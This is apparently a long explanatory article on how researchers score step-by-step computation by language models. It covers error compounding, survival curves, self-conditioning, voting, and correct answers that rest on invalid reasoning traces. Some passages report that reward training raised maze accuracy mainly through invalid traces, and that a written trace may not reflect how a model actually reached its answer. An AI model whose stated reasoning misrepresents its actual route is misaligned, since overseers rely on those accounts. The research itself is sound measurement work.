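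A trace with no local errors can still end in a wrong answer. Among outputs that passed every local check, the first answer was right in 86.2 percent of Magistral's but only 45.1 percent of Sarvam-30B's. Small rounding errors can pass each check and still add up, and a model can complete every step without giving its answer in the required format. Sarvam's rate of readable answers fell by 51 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, so missing answers probably account for many of its failures.

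Skipped steps need their own rule, because a step whose input is missing can't be checked in the usual way. For example, the earlier trace 8, 16, 19, 38, 28 combines − 4 and + 7 into one step. A scorer that matches lines to operations by position would give it 2/6, since every line after the second would be compared with the wrong operation. A scorer that detects the missing line but credits neither it nor the step that depends on it would give 4/6. A scorer that computes 16 − 4 + 7 could accept the 19 and give 5/6, or 6/6 if it also counts the combined step as two.

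Leaving missing steps out of the score would favor models that write little. Sarvam-30B wrote values for only 56.6 percent of the steps on average, and a score based only on those would not measure the rest. Panda and colleagues avoid part of this problem by matching values to variable names instead of line numbers.

A scorer also has to decide what to do when a model writes two values for the same step. Panda and colleagues keep the first, so a corrected slip counts as an error. When they compared the last value with the gold trace instead, Nemotron's matching prefix rose from 43.1 to 54.0 percent, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 52.4 to 48.2 percent.

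## How errors at single steps add up to a wrong answer

A model that gets 99 percent of its steps right will complete a 100-step computation without error only about 37 percent of the time. Local step accuracy and full-trace match can therefore differ widely for the same model, even when both are correct. A simple formula relates the two, but real models only partly satisfy its assumptions.

### A constant chance of error

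Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, regardless of the step and of what came before, and never recovers from a mistake. The probability that it completes N steps is then p multiplied by itself N times, or pᴺ. To find the length H that it completes with probability s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues call H the "horizon length" and usually set s to 0.5. With p = 0.99, H is 0.6931/0.01005, or 68.97, so the chance of an error-free run first drops below one half at step 69. With p = 0.995, H is 138.3, and the chance first drops below one half at step 139. When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles H.

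Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks hide progress. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.81 extends the horizon from 3.1 steps to 3.3, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 extends it from 34 to 69. A test of single steps would show the same one-percentage-point gain in both cases. Raising p from about 0.989 to 0.995 doubles the horizon from 64 steps to 128.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula supports his pessimism if p stays fixed, because pᴺ then shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer, but it supports the optimism of Sinha and colleagues if p keeps rising.

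### One error rate, several scores

The same assumptions give a formula for prefix accuracy. The first i steps are all correct with probability pⁱ, so the expected number of correct steps before the first error is p + p² + … + pᴺ. Summing this series and dividing by N gives

expected prefix accuracy = p(1 − pᴺ) / (N(1 − p)).

For p = 0.95 and N = 20, the expected full-trace match, pᴺ, is only 0.358, while the formula gives 0.95 × 0.642 / (20 × 0.05), or 0.61. The table shows how this model's scores change as the task gets longer, if its step accuracy is also 0.95 after an error.

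| Number of steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local step accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Prefix accuracy | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Full-trace match | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A researcher would call the model steady based on the top row but say that it collapses based on the bottom row. Prefix accuracy falls more slowly than full-trace match, as it did in ProcBench. But the expected number of correct steps before the first error can't exceed p/(1 − p), which is 19 here, so prefix accuracy also approaches zero on very long tasks.

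The choice of score also matters when researchers compare models of different sizes on a task of fixed length. If five models have step accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, their full-trace matches on 20 steps will be about 0, 0.1, 1, 12 and 82 percent. Step accuracy rises by about the same amount from each model to the next, but full-trace match makes the last two models seem to have an ability that the first three lack.

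This effect was central to an earlier dispute over emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered another explanation. According to the ReFORM Reading Group's (2026) slides on the paper, the underlying quantity is the chance of getting each token right, and discontinuous scores create the apparent jump in ability. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was correct, the ability improved gradually with model size.

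Quanta Magazine adds that other scientists don't think this fully rules out emergence. The jump in the accuracy of complete answers is also real for anyone who needs the whole sum to be right. With the finer score, researchers may be able to predict the jump if they know how errors at different steps combine.

### Survival curves and per-step error rates

Two curves can describe how a model fails over the course of a task. The survival curve S(i) is the share of runs that are still free of error after step i. The per-step error rate h(i) is the chance of an error at step i among the runs that were correct until then:

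h(i) = 1 − S(i) / S(i − 1).

If 1,000 runs have a 1 percent error rate at every step, about 366 are still correct after 100 steps, and about four of those fail at the next step. The survival curve has fallen by almost two thirds, but the error rate hasn't changed. A falling survival curve is therefore no evidence that a model gets worse at later steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to software agents, measuring task length by the time a human needs. If an agent's error rate per minute is constant, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should therefore complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length it completes 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the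 evaluation organization METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Later analyses found that success declined more slowly with task length than a constant error rate predicts. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord concluded in 2026 that the error rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape.

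Suppose that half the problems in a set are easy, with a 1 percent error rate per step, and half are hard, with a 10 percent rate. The combined error rate is 5.5 percent at the first step. After 20 steps, 87 percent of the runs with no errors so far are on easy problems, so the combined rate has dropped to 2.2 percent, and after 40 steps it is 1.2 percent. The model appears to become more accurate as it goes, but its error rate on each problem never changed. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

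### The Turing machine experiment

The results of Lima and colleagues show how easy it is to confuse the two curves. They generated 116 random Turing machines that halt after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps, and ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on all of them. Each model went through the machines twice, once with the full conversation in view and once with only the instructions, the rule table and the current tape. This made 928 runs, each of which ended at the first error. The accuracy at transition i, where a transition is one step of the machine, is

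A(i) = runs with at least i correct steps / runs on machines that need at least i steps.

Lima and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy drops below 25 percent from 60 transitions onward. A run counts as correct at step 60 only if all of its first 60 steps were correct, so A(i) is a survival curve. If the error rate is constant, a value of 25 percent at step 60 implies a step accuracy of 0.25^(1/60), or about 97.7 percent. Lima and colleagues instead interpret the result to mean that the model "predicts a correct transition only about 25% of the time". At that step accuracy, a model would get all 60 steps right less than once in 10³⁶ runs.

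The 97.7 percent is a rough estimate. Only 44 of the machines run for 60 steps or more, so 25 percent corresponds to 11 runs, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 97 to 98.5 percent. The set of machines also changes along the curve, because those that halt after 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps are not counted after that. A(i) can therefore rise from one step to the next, which is impossible for the survival curve of a fixed set of runs.

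Lima and colleagues also report that accuracy drops sharply after 20 transitions. With a constant step accuracy of 97.7 percent, 63 percent of runs would have no errors through step 20, and 40 percent would have none through step 40. The drop would suggest a rising error rate only if accuracy stayed well above 63 percent at step 20 and still fell to 25 percent by step 60.

The models generally did better when given the full conversation. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier explanations help the model with the current step. Every earlier step in the conversation is correct, so the history works like a set of good examples.

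### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues let their runs continue after an error. In their main experiment on running sums, the model receives one word per turn and writes no reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with the same accuracy at every step would fail this often only if that accuracy were about 95.5 percent or less, which is well below Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn.

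The first turn is a poor guide to later turns partly because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a value and copy it. In separate tests of each part of the task, models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and declined further when they also had to look up the numbers. Multiplying the accuracies of the separate operations would therefore overestimate the accuracy of a full step.

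Local step accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline with an error-free history had to come from the conversation's length, and any further decline when the history contained errors had to come from those errors.

When the history was correct, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the drop was smaller in the larger ones. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". They suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation of its text will continue a record full of mistakes with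 more mistakes.

This is good evidence that p isn't constant, but it doesn't explain why error-free runs become rare so quickly. A run that is still correct at turn 15 has no errors in its history, so self-conditioning can't have affected it. The effect lowers local step accuracy after the first error but doesn't change the survival curve, prefix accuracy or full-trace match. Qwen3-32B's early failures must have other causes, such as the growing conversation or the harder additions after the first turn.

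Qwen3 models that could think before answering kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons: training with rewards may weaken the tendency to continue the existing pattern, and the set-up removes the thinking from earlier turns. They also found that the models' thinking doesn't refer back to their earlier answers, so the models may recompute the total from the list of words instead of working from the previous total. Written reasoning alone didn't prevent the problem, since Gemma3 models with step-by-step reasoning in their history still did worse when that history contained errors.

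Other remedies had mixed results. Telling Gemma3 to check its previous total helped at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then fell faster. A majority vote over several answers helped only a little. Gemma3 12B did considerably better when it was shown only its most recent turns. Removing the history generally made models worse in the Turing machine experiment, but there Lima and colleagues removed only correct steps, whereas the Gemma3 history that Sinha and colleagues removed also contained mistakes.

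The evidence outside such controlled tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of software agents and estimated that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They looked mainly for repeated mistakes, but an agent may repeat a mistake because it still misunderstands the task, even if its earlier output has no influence.

### The same step in a longer task

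The constant-error model also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao tested this with a chain of small calculations, xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ, in which every value was between 0 and 9. The prompt listed all the coefficients a and b. Each 24-step problem was the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem.

In the first of four experiments, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, with thinking turned on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when the task continued to step 48. In a second experiment, the chance of an error in steps 19 to 24, among runs that were correct through step 18, was 1.8 percent in the short task and 13.4 percent in the long one. The drop was even larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96.

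The longer lists of coefficients seem to cause most of Qwen3-8B's loss in accuracy. When Zhao gave it the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values, most of the loss remained, although the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss. The design can't show whether the models had trouble finding the right coefficient or made more mistakes because they wrote longer reasoning.

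The error rate also rose within the long tasks. If it had been the same in the second half of a 48-step problem as in the first, the share of fully correct runs in the first experiment would have been about 50 percentage points higher. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell back to about that of the short task. Estimating p from short problems and raising it to a higher power would therefore have greatly overestimated the share of fully correct runs on long problems.

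Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the formula pᴺ for a related reason. They report that it fits poorly because errors at different steps aren't independent. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of task, including list reversal, binary addition and the Tower of Hanoi.

In their account, a model mixes a little irrelevant information into each prediction when it weighs the earlier text. These small deviations accumulate with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token only when the total passes a threshold. The resulting formula for accuracy at length c is

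a(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is its incomplete version, r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of ways in which a prediction can go wrong. When q = 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with a constant step accuracy of 0.99, with r chosen so that both give 50 percent at 69 steps.

| Length of task | 20 | 35 | 69 | 138 | 690 |
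|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, independent errors | 82% | 70% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Accumulating noise, q = 2 | over 99.9% | 93% | 50% | 16% | 0.7% |

When noise accumulates over the steps, the model is almost perfect on short tasks and then fails rather suddenly as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli found this pattern in the Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt contained a simple rule for every move. They argue that small accumulated errors explain it better than a failure to reason, which a tester might infer from the sudden drop.

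The good fit is only moderate evidence for their mechanism, because a formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many curves, and a version in which the noise builds up more slowly with length fits about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit when the prompt prescribed a particular method, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

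### Recovery and voting

The formula pᴺ also rules out recovery. Suppose instead that a correct state becomes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong state returns to the correct value with probability r. The chance that the state at step N is correct is then

r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − e − r)ᴺ.

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, final-answer accuracy levels off at about 83 percent. Full-trace match is still 0.99ᴺ, which is 37 percent at 100 steps and keeps falling as N grows. A small chance of recovery therefore greatly raises final-answer accuracy in a long computation, but does not affect scores that stop at the first error.

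Some models recover from errors that researchers insert. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models continued from reasoning that contained a planted mistake. According to a language model that judged the outputs, they corrected the mistake in 27 percent of the continuations and reached the right answer without using it in another 45 percent. Under fixed scoring rules, these figures were 18 and 39 percent. By both methods, most continuations reached the right answer, but models may notice a planted mistake more easily than one they made themselves.

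A system outside the model can also correct its errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A new copy of the model produced each move, seeing only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The per-step error rate hardly changed as the puzzle grew, which fits Zhao's finding that a fresh start restores accuracy.

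For each move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If there is only one competing wrong answer and the votes are independent, the correct move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and no voting, the chance of completing the puzzle would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. A lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion per move, so the whole run would succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

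The votes weren't fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes for a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. The researchers reduced such cases by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. Voting can't correct a step where the model prefers the wrong answer, because more votes make that answer more likely to win.

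### Measurements since GPT-5

Sinha and colleagues used a different test for GPT-5's long run than for their survival curves. They gave each model many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number at which the final sum was right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate is constant and errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one in 540.

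These are effective error rates, because only the final sum is scored and a model can notice and fix a slip while thinking. They are also imprecise, because each frontier model was run only 20 to 50 times, and they don't carry over to other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimated error rate on Turing machines is 2.3 percent, about 12 times its rate on running sums. Sums are unusually easy because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested chains of matrix multiplications, where thinking also greatly increased the number of steps models could complete.

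The closest 2026 measurement uses a different task and a much smaller model. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model carried four large numbers from one call to the next. The code was correct in 21 (62 percent) of the 34 runs that produced one.

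Pai and Xian conclude that the limit on long computations isn't fundamental. But pᴺ predicts this result for a step accuracy of 99.75 percent, so the result is evidence of a low error rate more than of a flaw in the formula. Another 71 runs never produced a code. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 20 percent and the implied step accuracy to 99.2 percent, though some were development runs that the researchers aborted.

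The failures weren't spread evenly over the computation. In seven of the long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, which no successful run did. Success also depended on whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning. Runs without it usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls, even when the same text appeared elsewhere in the conversation. The same model's per-step error rate therefore depended on how the surrounding software handled its reasoning.

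## How often correct answers come with incorrect steps

A run that contains a mistake can still end on the right answer, as Trace B does. Final-answer accuracy therefore overstates how often a model carries out a computation correctly. The size of the overstatement depends on how many runs contain a mistake and how often those runs still reach the right answer.

Every run falls into one of four cases, because its answer is right or wrong and its trace is valid or invalid. A trace is valid if the rules of the problem permit every step, even if it differs from the gold trace. Traces A, B and C are all invalid, and only B has the right answer. A valid trace can also come with a wrong answer, for instance if the model miscopies the result at the end.

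Let v be the share of runs with both a valid trace and a right answer, and let g be the share of the remaining runs that still reach the right answer. Then

final-answer accuracy = v + (1 − v)g,

share of right answers with a valid trace = v / (v + (1 − v)g).

With g = 0.3, 97 percent of correct answers have a valid trace when v = 0.9, but only 27 percent do when v = 0.1. The table shows the share of correct answers with an invalid trace.

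| | v = 0.9 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.04 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 26% |
| g = 0.3 | 3.2% | 23% | 73% |
| g = 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% | 82% |

Within each row, faulty runs are equally likely to reach the right answer, but the share of right answers that come with invalid traces rises as faultless runs become rarer. A high share can therefore simply mean that the task is hard for the model.

### Word problems that a program can check

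Puduppully and colleagues counted all four cases for iGSM, the computer-generated word problems whose arithmetic wraps around at 23. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The solver must find the number of organs in a salt marsh. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 18 ilea. That makes 39 organs per manatee, which wraps around to 16, and 21 × 16 wraps around to 14. The problem also includes the number of walruses in an estuary, which the solver doesn't need.

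A program checks four things in each trace: whether the model defined every name before using it, whether each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. For example, a trace fails the second check if the model counts a manatee's organs by adding the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of salivary glands, even if both numbers are 21.

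The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces without unnecessary steps. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test had 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, up to 23 operations. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Operations | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 98.8% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 58.0% |
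| Right answer and valid trace (v) | 98.3% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Share of right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 31.6% |
| g | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was about sixty times higher on the long problems, but g, the chance that a faulty run still reaches the correct answer, hardly changed. The share rose because many more runs contained errors, so fewer correct answers came from faultless runs.

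The 31.6 percent is therefore not a general rate, even for this benchmark. The creators of iGSM reported that their model solved 76.8 percent of the 23-operation problems with a valid trace, almost twice the share that Puduppully and colleagues achieved with the same recipe. If g was also 0.3 for that model, only about 8 percent of its right answers had an invalid trace. The value of g also varies between training runs. In a second run, accuracy at 23 operations was 47.3 percent and about 32 percent of the right answers had invalid traces, which implies a g of about 0.22.

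### How a wrong step can leave the answer unchanged

In most of these results, g is about twice the 15 percent that always answering zero would score, because many wrong steps don't affect the answer. At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces, and the table sorts them by the fault the checker found.

| Fault in the trace | Number of right answers |
|---|---|
| The trace does not parse | 352 |
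| A step reads the wrong quantity but gets the right number | 234 |
| A wrong value is later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reaches the answer, which is still right | 20 |
| A step refers to an earlier quantity incorrectly | 14 |
| A step defines a quantity that is not in the problem | 6 |
| The model never uses the wrong value again | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

Among the traces that the checker could read, the most common reason an error left the answer correct was that two quantities happened to be equal. In one problem, the number of thalami in a stork is 7 more than the number of organs in an owl. The model instead added 7 to the number of cells in an owl, which gave the right result because both counts were zero. Every number in such a trace can match the gold trace, giving perfect scores on intermediate accuracy and full-trace match. The same error would produce a wrong answer if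 the two counts differed.

Multiplying by zero hides an error even when the wrong number differs from the correct one. In another trace, the calculation required the number of cells in a cheetah's mitral valve, but the model used the number in a different organ. The cheetah in this problem has no mitral valves, so the product was zero with either number.

An error can also cancel without a second mistake like the one in Trace B. One model calculated a national park's animal count as 15 instead of 6. The next quantity was 5 more than this count, and the answer was 9 times the difference between the two. The difference is 5 whatever the count is, so the model's answer was still correct.

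Taking a maximum or minimum has a similar effect, although the iGSM problems don't use either. The larger of 40 and 12 is still 40 if the model miscalculates the 12 as 13. In one of the LogiNumSynth puzzles, an error left the final answer correct for this reason.

Before any model is tested, the executor can estimate how often a wrong step would still lead to a correct final answer. It changes one gold value at random, carries out the remaining steps correctly, and records how often the final answer stays the same. In the running example it never does, because adding, subtracting and doubling all carry the difference through to the end. In a task with many zeros or comparisons, the final answer would stay the same far more often.

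Some faults in the table are more serious than others. Among the traces that parse, only 143 right answers came after the model used a wrong number that had no effect on the answer. That is 6 percent of all right answers at this length. The traces that don't parse could raise this to about 21 percent, but some of them contain only a notation error. In one, the model wrote U for a quantity it had defined as u.

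None of the 750 traces failed the arithmetic check, though some that don't parse may contain arithmetic mistakes. In 384 of the 750, the checker found the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem, so a scorer who only checked each sum against the numbers the model had written would have missed it.

The checker verifies which quantities a step combines but not how the step combines them. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed every check and still ended in a wrong answer. In one such trace, an enclosure held 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 1 lizard with 8 bones and 7 crocodiles with none, for a total of 20. The model multiplied the 7 crocodiles by the lizard's 8 bones and the 1 lizard by the crocodiles' 0. It used the right six quantities and made no arithmetic mistake, but its total was 68, which wraps around to 22. A wrong pairing could also give the right total by chance, so some of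 the traces counted as valid may be faulty too.

### Training on the wrong traces

If models can reach right answers through invalid traces, the content of the traces may not matter. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on "swapped" traces, which pair each problem and its right answer with the working for an unrelated problem. For other models, they shuffled the words and symbols in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. None of these models wrote a valid trace. The table shows how often their answers were right.

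| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

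The model trained on swapped traces answered 81.7 percent of the problems in the first column correctly, and the model trained without traces did slightly better. Nearly half of those problems have four operations or fewer, and small models can evidently solve short problems without writing any steps. The 81.7 percent is therefore weak evidence that meaningless working is almost as good as real working. On problems with 20 or more operations, where the working should matter most, the model trained on swapped traces did no better than answering zero every time.

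The model trained on traces with 30 percent of their sentences shuffled was right three times as often at 15 operations as the model trained without traces. This is good evidence that a trace can be useful without being valid, but not that its content is irrelevant. The shuffled block still contains the names and numbers from the original working, and the sentences after it are in order. In one example, the model's first readable sentence used the correct value, 13, from the shuffled block. Validity is an all-or-nothing score, so this trace gets the same score as one about an unrelated problem.

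Even a valid trace can copy its form from the training data. The creators of iGSM had interpreted their model's short solutions as evidence of planning, because the model computed only the quantities that the question needed. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, it did the same. They also gave the original model old problems with the question changed to ask about a different quantity. It still answered about 87 percent of those with 20 operations correctly, but it was more likely to include unnecessary steps, most of which were for solving the old question.

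### Searching mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment earlier, in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to reproduce the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then write a path to the goal.

A* keeps a list of open cells. At each step, it closes the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled and the estimated distance to the goal, then adds that cell's free neighbours to the list. It stops when it closes the goal. The trace records every cell that A* opens or closes, along with both distances. To check a model's trace, a program replays it and rejects it if, for example, the model opens a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the list, or gives a path that differs from the one its search found. Neither the search nor the path has to be optimal.

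On mazes without loops, the model found a correct path 79.9 percent of the time, and 97.7 percent of those paths came with a valid trace. A second model, trained and tested on mazes with randomly placed walls, found a correct path 56.2 percent of the time, and 81.1 percent of those paths came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested Searchformer, a group of released models that other researchers had trained on A* traces. These models, with 15 million to 175 million parameters, also produced many correct paths with invalid traces, so the mismatch isn't specific to one team's training.

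Correct paths came with invalid traces more often when searches were longer, as correct answers had with incorrect steps in longer word problems. In an experiment with a smaller training set, 12 percent of the correct paths had an invalid trace when the searches were as long as those in training. For the longest searches, this rose to 48 percent, while the share of correct paths fell from 67.8 to 16.2 percent. The percentage with invalid traces rose even though runs without a valid trace became less likely to succeed. Calculating g from these figures shows that it fell from about 0.20 to 0.09.

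When a model gives a correct path through a maze despite errors in its search, many of those errors are probably in parts of the search that don't affect the path. A* explores many dead ends, and a mistake in one of them makes the whole trace invalid. Lucky guesses are rare, because a path can take dozens of moves. The model also sometimes gives a different path from the one its search found. This happened after an error-free search in about 8 percent of all runs by the model trained on mazes without loops.

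Swapped traces had a very different effect on the mazes than on the word problems. The table gives the share of correct paths for the models trained from scratch on mazes without loops and for Qwen3-8B, an existing language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same type of maze. The training data did not include the corridor mazes, which have longer passages and fewer junctions.

| Training data | From scratch, familiar mazes | From scratch, corridor mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, corridor mazes |
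|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Models trained from scratch with traces from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained with the correct traces, and both did far better than models trained without traces. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the unrelated traces led to much better results than the correct ones (89.1 against 56.2 percent). This is the strongest evidence that a trace can help a model without describing the problem it accompanies.

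The Qwen3-8B results seem to be evidence against this, though Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with it. Training on swapped traces did not improve accuracy over training on paths alone, whereas training on correct traces raised it by 21 points on the corridor mazes. Every correct path that the model trained on correct traces found on those mazes had a valid trace. On mazes with open, cave-like spaces, however, correct traces lowered accuracy from 61.5 to 53.4 percent, and only a third of the correct paths had a valid trace.

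Puduppully and colleagues suggest why swapped traces failed on long word problems but not on unfamiliar mazes. A new type of maze has a different layout on the same grid, while a word problem with more operations requires more steps in sequence. On this account, the content of the written steps matters when the computation is too long for the model to do without writing it down.

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their models further, rewarding them only for correct paths. For the model trained on mazes with random walls, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. As a share of all runs, correct paths with a valid trace fell from about 46 to 39 percent and those with an invalid trace rose from 11 to 50 percent, so the whole improvement came from runs with invalid traces. On mazes without loops,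 the same training raised accuracy from 79.9 to 89.6 percent and left validity at about 98 percent, which shows that the drop in validity isn't inevitable.

### Larger models and ordinary prose

These experiments used small models or rigid formats. The evidence from larger models varies in quality. Panda and colleagues used a program to check arithmetic procedures, and for seven models, 12 to 20 percent of all examples had a right answer but a wrong step. Process scores in LogiNumSynth and StepCodeReasoner were also well below the answer scores. Such checks reveal little about a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which seldom showed its steps and often put its answer near the start of its output.

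Long reasoning in ordinary prose is harder to judge, because a model can make a mistake, notice it and start again. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned 1,260 traces from five models into graphs showing which earlier steps each step uses. Another language model then judged whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was correct. Most of the reasoning models' incorrect steps were not used to derive the final answer. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a final answer about six times.

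If a model corrects a mistake and continues from the corrected value, its answer follows from correct steps, although a strict checker would call the trace invalid. Counting traces with at least one wrong step therefore overstates how often reasoning models reach right answers by wrong reasoning. The graphs can separate corrected mistakes from uncorrected ones, but only as reliably as the language models that drew the graphs and judged the steps.

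*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher rates. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 50 to 69 percent of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate, which the paper suggests may be because its longer explanations left more room for error. Reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's own measure of reasoning quality. The rates therefore depend on that threshold, and they are weaker evidence than a count of steps that break a stated rule.

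### Validity and faithfulness

A valid trace gives a correct route to the answer, but the model may not have taken that route. A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model used to produce the answer. A model that has memorized an answer from its training data could write out correct working that played no part in producing it, and that trace would be valid but unfaithful. Trace A is invalid, but it would be faithful if the model computed 13 and worked from it.

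Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that researchers should measure both the final answer and the steps. They define reasoning as a search in which intermediate results determine what to do next and when to stop. A correct answer is weak evidence of such a search, because the model may have recalled it or picked it by a familiar association. They also argue that the written steps are the natural place to look for the search, because a language model can do only a limited amount of sequential work per token and has to continue a long computation through the text it writes.

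They rank the evidence for a claim about reasoning. Right answers alone are the weakest, and a trace that nobody has tested adds little. Stronger evidence requires a check of the steps, preferably by a program, and two scores:

step validity rate = the average share of valid steps per trace,

verified solution rate = the share of traces in which every step is valid.

If we check each step of Traces A, B and C from the model's own previous state, the step validity rate is 0.78, the average of 5/6, 4/6 and 5/6. The verified solution rate is 0.

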